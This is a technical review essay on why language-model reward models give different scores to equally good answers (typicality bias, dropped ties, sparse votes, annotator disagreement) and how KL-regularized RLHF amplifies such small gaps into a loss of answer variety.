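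Standard reward models can do much better when their training data suits the task. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained them on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories and tested them on another 2,480. A Bradley-Terry reward model reached 78%, the same as a generative reward model, so written-out reasoning isn't essential. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Ying and colleagues, because LitBench doesn't control for correctness in the same way and takes its labels from Reddit upvotes, which Ying and colleagues criticize as affected by popularity and timing.

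Newer tests change the judges or the material. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), professional screenwriters judge 500 pairs of stories that deliberately differ in dialogue, pacing or plot. *StoryAlign* (2026) gathers about 100,000 training pairs, many of them automatically. In some pairs, the winner is a human-written story. In others, it is a story that a model wrote with a human-written continuation as a guide. The team assumed that this guidance produces the better story and checked that assumption on 20 pairs. A reward model could learn from such data to recognize human prose rather than good stories.

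None of these benchmarks can show whether a reward model gives equally good stories similar scores, because every pair in them has a winner. A reward model could pick the winner in every pair and still give two equally good poems very different scores. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, explicitly excludes ties.

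The low accuracy still matters for ties. A reward model that picks the better piece of writing only 53% of the time gives the two pieces different scores in nearly every pair, and best-of-N selection and RLHF both act on the difference. Most of that difference can't reflect the quality that the annotators saw.

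## Are atypical answers the ones that lose?

The differences between the scores of equally good answers could be random, with one reward model favoring "June" and another "November". Reward models could also consistently favor typical answers, the ones to which a base model (a language model trained only to predict text) gives high probability. That bias would probably reduce variety more than random differences would, because a policy already gives typical answers most often and the reward would make them even more frequent.

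### A test on human ratings

The best-known evidence for typicality bias comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, which appeared at ICML 2026. The paper is mainly about a prompting method, but it begins with a model of the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real usefulness of response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model gives that response, so its logarithm measures how typical the response is. The weight α sets how much reward a response gains for being typical. The last term, ε, is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

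Estimating α takes data in which real usefulness stays fixed while typicality varies. For this the team used *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset in which contractors rated each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It yielded 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The team treated correctness as real usefulness and helpfulness as the reward, and fitted a logistic regression:

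P(i gets a higher helpfulness rating than j) = σ(α · (ℓ_i − ℓ_j))

In this formula, ℓ is a response's average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of one. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with typicality in place of the score. If raters ignored typicality, α would be near zero. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, about eight and nine standard errors above zero. The team also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor, and estimated α at 0.46 and 0.49.

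### How large the effect is

α is measured in log-odds per nat, and a lead of one nat means a response's tokens are on average about 2.7 times as probable. With α at 0.57, a response with that lead has a 64% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. Most pairs are closer than that. The paper's odds ratios imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats, and a response with a lead of that size wins about 59% of the time. The paper's reported gain of 17 to 19 percentage points compares a response one standard deviation behind with one that is one standard deviation ahead.

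The reward formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the regression uses the average per token. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a difference of 0.6 nats per token adds up to 60 nats. Multiplying that by 0.57 would give a reward gap of 34, which would make the more typical response almost certain to win, but in the data it wins 59% of the time. The α that fits whole responses of this length would be about 0.006. The reward formula can use 0.57 unchanged only when answers are a single token long.

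### Other datasets

Most preference datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so for its appendix the team simply measured how often the preferred response is also the more probable one. It drew 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets and computed each response's probability under five base models.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Preferred response was more probable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
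| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe these rates as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest rates fall below that range. With 2,500 pairs the standard error is 1 point, so 51.6% could easily be chance. More importantly, these comparisons don't hold correctness fixed. A response may have won because it was correct, and correct answers may also be more probable.

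The team reads the results as evidence about human annotators, but one of the datasets was labeled by GPT-4. Language-model judges may have their own bias. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges give higher ratings to text that they find more predictable, whoever wrote it, and that for many judges this tendency is stronger than in people. Predictability doesn't fully explain their preferences, since in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favored their own code when the comparison was limited to the most predictable outputs. Still, because models now label so much preference data, typicality bias could enter the labels without coming from human annotators.

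### Why people might favor familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues took their psychological explanations from earlier research and ran no experiments on annotators. Some of the explanations apply better than others to rating chatbot text.

Processing fluency is the explanation that fits best. People tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and of higher quality, so an annotator comparing two long responses may well favor the one that is easier to read. However, a base model's log-probability is only a rough proxy for ease of reading, and being easy to read is partly a real merit.

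Schema congruity theory predicts that people accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe. With a closed list of answers, such as the colors of the rainbow, an annotator might accept "blue" at once but stop to question "indigo". That doubt would also lower the correctness rating of "indigo", so a test on pairs with equal correctness ratings would miss much of the effect.

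The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like things more after meeting them repeatedly. An annotator usually reads a given response once, so the effect would have to work through stock phrases and familiar plots. The team also cites the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come easily to mind. It mainly concerns how common something seems, so it is the least direct of the four.

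People sometimes prefer less familiar text. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert readers tended to choose the passage that a language-model judge had scored as more novel, and each extra point of novelty multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.88. The creative-writing annotators in *Beyond Correctness* were looking for original ideas and emotional force, which probably favors some atypical text. The preference for familiar text in the HelpSteer ratings may depend a lot on who the raters are and what they think they are rating.

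### Other explanations for a positive α

Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. In the guidelines for *HelpSteer2* (2024), the successor to HelpSteer, a correctness rating of 3 out of 4 means mostly accurate with a little information missing. Two responses can both earn a 3 while missing different things, and the one that reflects a better understanding of the request should get a higher helpfulness rating.

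Equal correctness ratings also don't mean that both responses are correct. Two responses that each mix right and wrong information would both get a 2 and count as a matched pair. The regression's outcome is which response got the higher helpfulness rating, so it describes only pairs in which raters saw a difference in helpfulness. It can't show how often they would have called two equally correct responses a tie.

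The published regressions control only for correctness, although HelpSteer also has ratings for coherence, complexity and verbosity. An incoherent response is likely to be both improbable and unhelpful, so part of α may reflect coherence. Length could matter too, because later tokens have more context and are easier to predict, which tends to raise the average log-probability of longer responses. Adding the other ratings as controls would be an easy and useful check.

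More probable text may also simply be better. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to rate GPT-2's continuations. The least probable continuations were nonsense. Ratings rose with probability up to a point, then fell because the most probable continuations tended to repeat themselves. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's ordinary samples lay past that point, so more probable text was on average better across nearly all of its normal output.

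*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher et al., 2022) proposes that good text carries about as much information as natural language usually does, and that people dislike text with much more or much less. If so, a linear bonus for log-probability can't be right everywhere, because it would give the largest reward to text that repeats itself endlessly. A positive α could still be a fair summary over the narrower range of text that chatbots produce.

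The sign of the correlation between reward and probability can even depend on how researchers group the text. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that when an RLHF-trained model generates large batches of text, the batches with higher average reward have lower average log-probability under the model from before training. This happens because the two quantities, suitably weighted, add up to nearly the same total in every large batch. Individual texts can show the opposite pattern, an instance of Simpson's paradox. The correlation therefore isn't evidence of bias unless researchers hold quality fixed.

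### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

The HelpSteer result is about human ratings. A reward model trained on such ratings could copy their lean, exaggerate it or lose it.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of the original RewardBench leaderboard. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

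For each reward model and question, they tested whether more frequent English words got higher scores. Positive words tend to be more common than negative ones, and "love" is a better answer than "murder" regardless of frequency, so they repeated the test, controlling for how positive or negative each word is. The table counts the reward models in which frequent words scored significantly higher.

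| Question | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Christian and colleagues compare the result to the mere-exposure effect and suspect that reward models inherit it from their base models. They stress that it survived the control. It did for "worst", but for "best" it mostly disappeared. Some of that drop could come from having less data, since the control only works for words with a sentiment rating.

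This is suggestive evidence of typicality bias, but a word can be common in English without being a typical answer. "Table", for example, would be a very unusual answer to any of these questions. Even after the control, the words also aren't equally good answers. The highest scores didn't always go to common words either, and one Gemma-based model's top ten included "sonder", a word coined in 2012.

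### What reward models inherit

In the 2025 study, two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but they had different base models. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Both answers are reasonable and close to equally good, but the two models ranked them in opposite order.

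Christian, Thompson and colleagues looked for the source of the difference in a follow-up presented at ICLR 2026, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"), and ranked the words by score in ten reward models, using 54 versions of the question. On the positive versions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (a gap measured in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models and none for Gemma-based ones.

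The base models' probabilities for these words showed the same split before any preference training. This is the closest published link between typicality and reward scores, because each group of reward models gave higher scores to words that were relatively probable under its own base model.

To rule out differences in training, the team trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and leveled off about a third of the way through without closing. With more data, the gap became small at around 100,000 pairs, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two at that point. Another developer's models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

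These experiments show that a reward model can favor some acceptable answers for reasons that don't come from the preference data, so cleaning up the labels wouldn't fix the problem. The experiments don't show that typical answers win in general, because they compare two themes across model families and don't test whether the more probable of two equally good answers scores higher.

Fein and colleagues came close to testing this on full-length responses. They compared the scores of five reward models with the probabilities that ten language models gave to 4,800 responses. They subtracted the median for the other nine language models from each probability measure, which isolates one model's style but removes most of what makes a text typical in general. The remaining correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4, both positive and negative, for some language models.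 Repeating the analysis without the subtraction would test typicality more directly, though it would still need a control for quality.

### The same meaning in a less typical form

Comparing dialects is another way to hold meaning fixed. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) measured how well nine base models predicted the same problems in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The AAVE versions were less probable by an average of 0.56 nats per token, close to the standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs.

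*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that 17 reward models gave to responses in standard English and in African American Language. When a rule-based program had translated the responses into the dialect, all 17 models preferred the standard version, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets with a standard English rewrite, six models preferred the standard version, nine preferred the dialect, and two had no clear preference.

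If reward models simply gave improbable text lower scores, the standard version should have won on both sets. The program's output may have lost partly because it was awkward, since speakers of the dialect had rated some of its transformations as only moderately natural. The human-written texts have a different weakness. They weren't answers to anything, so the reward models scored them with an empty prompt.

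Elle also tested ten reward models, but varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. The effects were small and changed direction between tasks. Answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the question was in standard English, while answers to planning problems scored higher when it was in the dialect. When single tokens were scored as answers to the "greatest thing ever" question, those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher on average than those found only in standard texts, such as "regardless". A reward model's preferences among isolated words may therefore not carry over to whole texts. Dialect is also an imperfect stand-in for typicality, because people have strong attitudes toward it that a reward model may have learned from the labels.

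### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would use many reward models to score answers that are known to be equally good and differ only in how typical they are. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have done this.

One-word answers from closed lists would suit the test best. Several base models would supply the probability of each answer given the prompt. For each reward model, a regression within prompts would then show how much the score rises per nat of log probability. The result could be compared with the HelpSteer estimate of α = 0.57, although that estimate comes from much longer texts. If a base model gives "blue" a probability of 30% and "indigo" 3%, the difference is 2.3 nats, and the HelpSteer estimate predicts a score gap of 1.3. A judge would then pick "blue" over "indigo" 79% of the time.

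A test should also include answers that are typical for one prompt and unusual for another. "Penguin" is an unusual reply to "Name a bird" but a typical one to "Name an animal that lives in Antarctica". If its score relative to other correct answers rises from the first prompt to the second, the cause can't be the word's length, its pleasantness or its frequency in English. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) used a similar reversal on 22 language models, but it didn't test reward models or use equally good answers. On multiple-choice questions with popular wrong options, about 29% of the models' errors were on questions that the same model got right when the popularity was reversed.

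People should judge the same answers, with "equally good" as an option. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared model and human preferences for other features, such as jargon and vagueness, by changing one feature at a time. A similar comparison here would help distinguish bias in the labels from error in the reward model. Training reward models from several base models on the same labels would then show whether each one favors the answers to which its own base model assigns high probability.

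The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 already contains much of the material. Adding the base-model probabilities would take little computing, and the human judgments would be the main expense.

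## Why does training on pairs turn ties into rankings?

The loss that developers use to train reward models doesn't favor "blue" over "indigo". Given enough unbiased comparisons of two equal answers, it leads to equal scores. To see why, suppose a share p of judges prefers answer A to answer B, and let d be the gap r(A) − r(B). Averaged over many judges, the loss is

L(d) = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

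The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) equals p, which means

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

When judges split evenly, p is 0.5 and the best gap is zero. Any other gap raises the average loss, from 0.69 at a gap of zero to 0.81 at a gap of 1 and 1.13 at a gap of 2. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) treats this solution as a standard result. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites proofs that fitting the Bradley-Terry model recovers the true scores when the data follow that model.

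The result holds even if judges can't call a tie. Judges who see no difference and pick at random will split about evenly, so the gap between the two answers' scores will shrink toward zero as votes accumulate. But this requires many votes and unbiased guesses, and preference datasets seldom have either.

### Where the ties go

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, with about 40,000 pairs, is one of the more careful public datasets. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", with no option for "equal" (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). The team averaged the three judgments that agreed most and rounded the result, which came out at zero for some pairs. NVIDIA released those pairs but left them out when it trained its reward models.

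Other developers also remove close pairs. Meta's Llama 3 developers discarded pairs with similar responses, and Alibaba's Qwen2 developers paired only the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) quote both teams in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

They also show why developers might discard tied pairs to get the best task performance. Their experiments used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which applies the pairwise loss to the policy without a separate reward model. For each sentence in a translation task, they sampled 32 translations and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher scorer still labeled the winner. Adding the tied pairs made the translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference model.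 It also kept the policy closer to the reference model, so tied pairs do hold gaps down. The formula predicts this because the ideal gap on a tie is zero.

How much this matters depends on what they throw out. Suppose 100 judges compare answers A and B, and 80 call it a tie, 12 prefer A and 8 prefer B.

| Treatment of the votes | Share for A | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count each tie as half a vote for each answer | 52% | 0.08 |
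| Drop the tie votes | 60% | 0.41 |
| Record only that A won | 100% | No finite value |
| Drop the pair | None | Set by other pairs |

Even researchers who want to preserve disagreement sometimes drop tie votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains on the share of annotators who preferred each response but leaves out MultiPref annotations that indicate a tie.

The number of ties that training could erase is hard to estimate because it depends on who judges the responses and how. In HelpSteer3, one vendor's annotators mostly said that one response was clearly better, while another vendor's judgments clustered around zero, which means no preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, though the prompts also differed.

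Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of about 160,000 pairs, has no ties. When *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) had language models relabel it, Llama marked 847 pairs as ties (roughly 0.5%) and Qwen marked 3,553 (roughly 2%). Human agreement suggests a much larger number. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) notes that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's annotators about 63% of the time, and 50 new participants agreed with the labels only 56% of the time. If people always agreed on clear pairs and guessed on the rest, 63% agreement would make about three-quarters of the pairs toss-ups. That estimate is probably too high, because some people disagree out of firm, opposite tastes, but it is far above the 2% that Qwen marked.

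### Too few votes

If k out of n judges prefer A, the gap that best fits their votes is

ln(k / (n − k))

With 13 votes out of 25, the gap is 0.08, which is close to a tie. With 2 out of 3, it is 0.69. With 1 out of 1, the formula divides by zero, and no finite gap is best because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Three judges can't produce a gap of zero, even when two answers are equally good. If each judge flips a coin, they split 2–1 three-quarters of the time. Otherwise they agree unanimously, which again leaves no finite gap. Even with 25 coin-flipping judges, the gap is within 0.2 of zero only 31% of the time. The standard error of the gap is about 2/√n, so it would take around 400 votes on one pair of equal answers to keep the gap within 0.2 of zero 95% of the time.

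Nobody collects 400 votes per pair. MultiPref has four, and *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly keeps one of them for training to imitate how developers usually collect data. *Judging with Confidence* uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce ten labels for each test pair, because most existing datasets have too few raters to estimate a probability reliably.

However, a reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so votes on similar pairs partly average out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested training on 300,000 noisy single labels from the Bradley-Terry model, about a third of which differed from the noise-free labels. The trend its theory predicts still appeared, but less cleanly, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

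Using several votes per pair shrinks the gaps. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one set of reward models on majority verdicts and another on the share of annotators who preferred each response. The models trained on shares had smaller gaps and tended to be better calibrated. The trade-off that Zhang and colleagues found on MultiPref was weaker on HelpSteer2. Training on every vote lowered the preferred response's predicted chance of winning from 67% to 63% on ties, and from 75% to 72% where annotators agreed on a winner.

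### Gaps that keep growing

For a pair with a single label, widening the gap d between the chosen and rejected scores always lowers the loss. The gradient with respect to d has magnitude σ(−d), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 0.007 when it leads by 5. It never reaches zero, so only something outside the loss can stop the gap from growing.

A penalty on large scores limits the gap between two answers' scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add one in their proofs because the loss may have no minimum without it. For two answers and one vote, their formula gives a gap of 2.1 if the penalty has a weight of 0.1, and 3.9 if the weight is 0.01. How strong a preference the model learns from the same vote therefore depends on the weight the developer chooses. In practice, the learning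 rate and the number of passes over the data also limit the gap.

Mohri and Zhong ran a small experiment in which the score gap grew between texts that mean the same thing. They made 100 pairs of such texts with almost the same wording, labeled one response in each pair as the winner, and trained a model on them with DPO. This produced a gap of about 1.70, which corresponds to an 85% preference for one of two equivalent texts. Their own method, which is meant to relax the pressure on near-synonyms, produced a gap of 6.32, or a preference of more than 99%. They count this as a success because the loss fell almost to zero. But a loss near zero on these pairs requires a preference near 100% for one of two equivalent texts, so their method did worse by the standard of equal scores for equal answers.

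They explain the different standard by proving that the usual losses can't guarantee correct rankings for neural networks unless the model keeps a minimum margin between the better and worse response. That is a good reason to want a wide margin when one response really is better, but not when the two are tied.

With a large dataset and a single pass over it, random labels shrink the score gaps instead of widening them. Wu flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. On held-out pairs, the chosen response's average lead halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. With half the labels flipped, which makes every label a coin flip, the gaps were centered on zero and the model made almost no confident predictions. This is close to what the formula predicts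 for unbiased votes. So runaway gaps are mainly a risk when a model can memorize its training pairs, either because there are few of them or because training repeats them many times. Malik and colleagues' runs fit this only in part, since extra passes lowered the Ties score at a high learning rate but raised it at a low one.

Accuracy barely reflects these changes. With 30% of the labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy was only 4.5 points lower. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with half its labels replaced at random averaged 75.7% on the original RewardBench, down from 84.3%.

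### How toss-ups acquire a pattern

People rarely guess at random, so their guesses don't cancel out as random ones would. Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences in quality that didn't exist.

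When annotators choose between equally good answers, a reward model can learn habits of theirs that depend on the text, such as favoring length. Suppose annotators judge 1,000 such pairs, one vote each, and choose the longer answer in 60% of them. Any single vote looks like noise, but the reward model can detect length, and the score gap that best fits all 1,000 votes is 0.41 in favor of the longer answer, with a standard error of about 0.06. The model will apply that preference to new prompts too. Collecting 10,000 more votes from the same annotators would make the estimate more precise but no smaller. A habit of choosing the answer on the right does little harm, because developers can randomize the order and the reward model scores each answer without information about its position on the screen.

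Familiar wording could work in the same way, which is how typicality bias in the labels would reach the scores. Formatting could too. It played a part in 20% of the MultiPref disagreements and 32% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand. Where some annotators like lists and others like paragraphs, their votes partly cancel, and only the remaining imbalance reaches the scores. Dataset builders can also create an imbalance on purpose through their instructions. For the coding part of HelpSteer3, NVIDIA asked annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments. That criterion is sensible, but it may decide the winner between two equally correct programs.

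Close pairs also have more influence on training than easy ones. The push on a pair with equal scores is 0.5, about ten times the push on a pair where the chosen response already leads by 3. Wu tested this by flipping 30% of the labels. Flipping labels on the pairs with the widest margins changed which response the smaller model scored higher in 23% of held-out pairs. Flipping them on the pairs with the narrowest margins changed it in 40%, nearly as many as when half of all labels were wrong. A consistent habit in labeling toss-ups could therefore affect the scores more than the number of toss-ups would suggest.

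Some patterns can appear without annotators' preferences. When Wu made every label a coin flip, small score gaps remained, and longer responses still tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Coin flips can't favor length, so the ordering probably came from the model that training started from. Wu describes this as a growing reliance on length, but that is less certain. The 0.39 isn't directly comparable to the 0.16 for clean labels, which is an ordinary correlation. By that measure, the link with length rose to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped, then fell to 0.15 with half flipped.

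### Answers that the data barely contain

In the standard recipe, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, the responses in the preference pairs come from the model that later serves as the reference model, so answers that model rarely gives are also rare in the training data. Suppose it answers "Name a color of the rainbow" with "blue" 40% of the time, and with "indigo" and "violet" 2% of the time each. Among 1,000 pairs of its answers, about 16 would compare blue with indigo, and probably one at most would compare indigo with violet. If blue and indigo are equally likely to win each comparison, 16 comparisons leave a standard error of 0.5 on the estimated reward gap between them.

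Real datasets have far fewer than 1,000 pairs per prompt. MultiPref, for example, has 10,461 pairs for 5,323 prompts, or about two each. With two pairs, "indigo" has an 8% chance of appearing. Drawing responses from many models, as NVIDIA did with 17 for HelpSteer3, helps only if the models' most common answers differ.

The reward model therefore mostly extrapolates its score for "indigo" from how it has scored similar answers to other prompts and from what it inherited from its base model. This need not lower the score. But if the unusual answers in the training pairs were mostly wrong, a reward model could learn to mark down unusual answers in general, including "indigo", which is correct, as well as "pink", which is not. This is a plausible but untested source of typicality bias.

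### When annotators want different things

Even with unlimited comparisons, training can turn a tie into a ranking if the annotators belong to groups with different tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues study hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that if every pair of answers is compared equally often, a reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others on average.

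In the invented example below, three-quarters of the annotators mildly prefer coffee and a quarter strongly prefer cocoa. The first three columns of numbers show enjoyment out of 10, and the last shows how often each drink beats the other two.

| Drink | Majority (75%) | Minority (25%) | Average | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 6 | 2 | 5.0 | 0.75 |
| Tea | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Cocoa | 4 | 8 | 5.0 | 0.25 |

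All three drinks give the same average enjoyment, but cocoa, the minority's favorite, comes last. With unlimited votes, the Bradley-Terry scores put coffee about 0.76 above tea and 1.51 above cocoa. A gap of 1.51 implies that 82% of people prefer coffee to cocoa, but only 75% do. The mismatch arises because no set of scores can fit all three comparisons exactly.

The ranking is right as a summary of which drink wins more often, but wrong if the reward model is supposed to measure how much good each answer does, because it shows a difference where there is none. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot for college applicants learns to say less about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, because most of its users are well off and would rather read something else. They also warn that the opposite policy, following whoever has the most extreme preferences, could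 be dangerous.

Another odd property of the Borda count is that the order of two answers can depend on a third. Suppose 60% of people rank coffee first, tea second and green tea third, and the other 40% rank tea first, green tea second and coffee third. Coffee beats each of the others 60 to 40. But everyone prefers tea to green tea, so tea wins with a Borda count of 0.7 to coffee's 0.6. If green tea had never appeared in the data, coffee would have won. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of work on learned voting rules, lists the failure to pick the option that beats every other as a known weakness that RLHF inherits.

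Hidden context can also come from the annotators' instructions. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one part of HH-RLHF and the less harmful one in the other, but the reward model's input doesn't include which instruction they followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply above a safe one 4% of the time, compared with 25% for a model trained on both sets.

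In the drinks example, collecting more votes can't reveal the average enjoyment, because a vote records which drink a person prefers but not by how much. If the minority's enjoyment of cocoa were 80 instead of 8, every label would be the same. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average value.

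## How does a small score gap become a loss of variety?

If a reward model scores "blue" 0.1 above "green", the Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that a judge prefers "blue" at 52%. But at β = 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' main runs, a policy fully trained on those scores would answer "blue" about seven times as often as "green", even if the reference model gave the two equally often.

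### The policy that RLHF aims for

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the sums run over all possible responses y. The solution takes a few lines. Multiply each response's reference probability by e^(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

G(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

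Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log G(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the first formula, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ G)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is G. Rafailov and colleagues built Direct Preference Optimization on this solution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) uses it to work out how varied a perfectly trained policy would be.

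For two answers A and B, Z cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The score gap is in the exponent, divided by β. The table shows how much a gap multiplies the reference model's odds.

| Score gap | Chance that a judge prefers A | Odds multiplied by, β = 1 | Odds multiplied by, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 51% | 1.04 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.2 | 55 |
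| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | about 5 × 10⁸ |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, e raised to the score gap is the judge's odds of preferring A. Training therefore raises those odds to the power 1/β, which is the 20th power when β = 0.05. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example with β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. A gap of 0.1 then multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

The penalty is weak because its size is limited. If the reference model gives each color of the rainbow a probability of one-seventh, a policy that always answers "blue" has a divergence of ln 7, or 1.95. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.097 points. Always answering "blue" therefore earns a higher score after the penalty than matching the reference model does, as soon as "blue" scores 0.1 above the average color.

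The near-ideal rainbow scores from the start of the report show the same thing. This table assumes that the reference model gives the seven colors equal probability.

| Answer | Score | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4.2 | 17% | 75% |
| Red, green (each) | 4.1 | 15% | 10% |
| Orange, yellow, violet (each) | 4.0 | 14% | 1.4% |
| Indigo | 3.9 | 12% | 0.2% |

Scores that looked almost perfect still produce a policy that answers "blue" three times out of four. Raising β to 0.43 makes "blue" only twice as likely as "indigo", while the score gap between "indigo" and "pink", a wrong answer, still multiplies the odds in favor of "indigo" by about 33,000.

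With the faulty scores, no β both preserves variety and suppresses wrong answers, because "blue" leads "indigo" by 3.7 while "indigo" leads "pink" by only 0.7. Limiting "blue" to twice the rate of "indigo" would take a β of 5.3, which would raise the odds of "indigo" over "pink" by just 14%. Wrong answers would be nearly as common as before training. So if a developer can tune β, the result depends on the size of the gaps among correct answers relative to the gaps between correct and wrong ones. The margin test in RewardBench 2 measures roughly this.

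β also decides which answer wins when the scores and the reference model disagree. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated two good answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the lower-scoring one was about 6.7 times as probable under the reference model. The formula predicts that the policy's favorite will switch at β = 0.13. In their simulation, it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

All of this describes a policy at the end of training, and developers often stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because training still moves the policy toward the same target.

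### When the gaps follow typicality

If score gaps among equally good answers were random, they would sometimes favor "indigo" and make a policy more varied than its reference model. Gaps from typicality bias always favor the answers that are already common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues put their model of the reward, in which a response gains α · log π_ref(y) for being typical, into the solution above. Since e raised to (α/β) · log π_ref(y) is just π_ref(y) to the power α/β, the result is

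π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r_true(y)/β)

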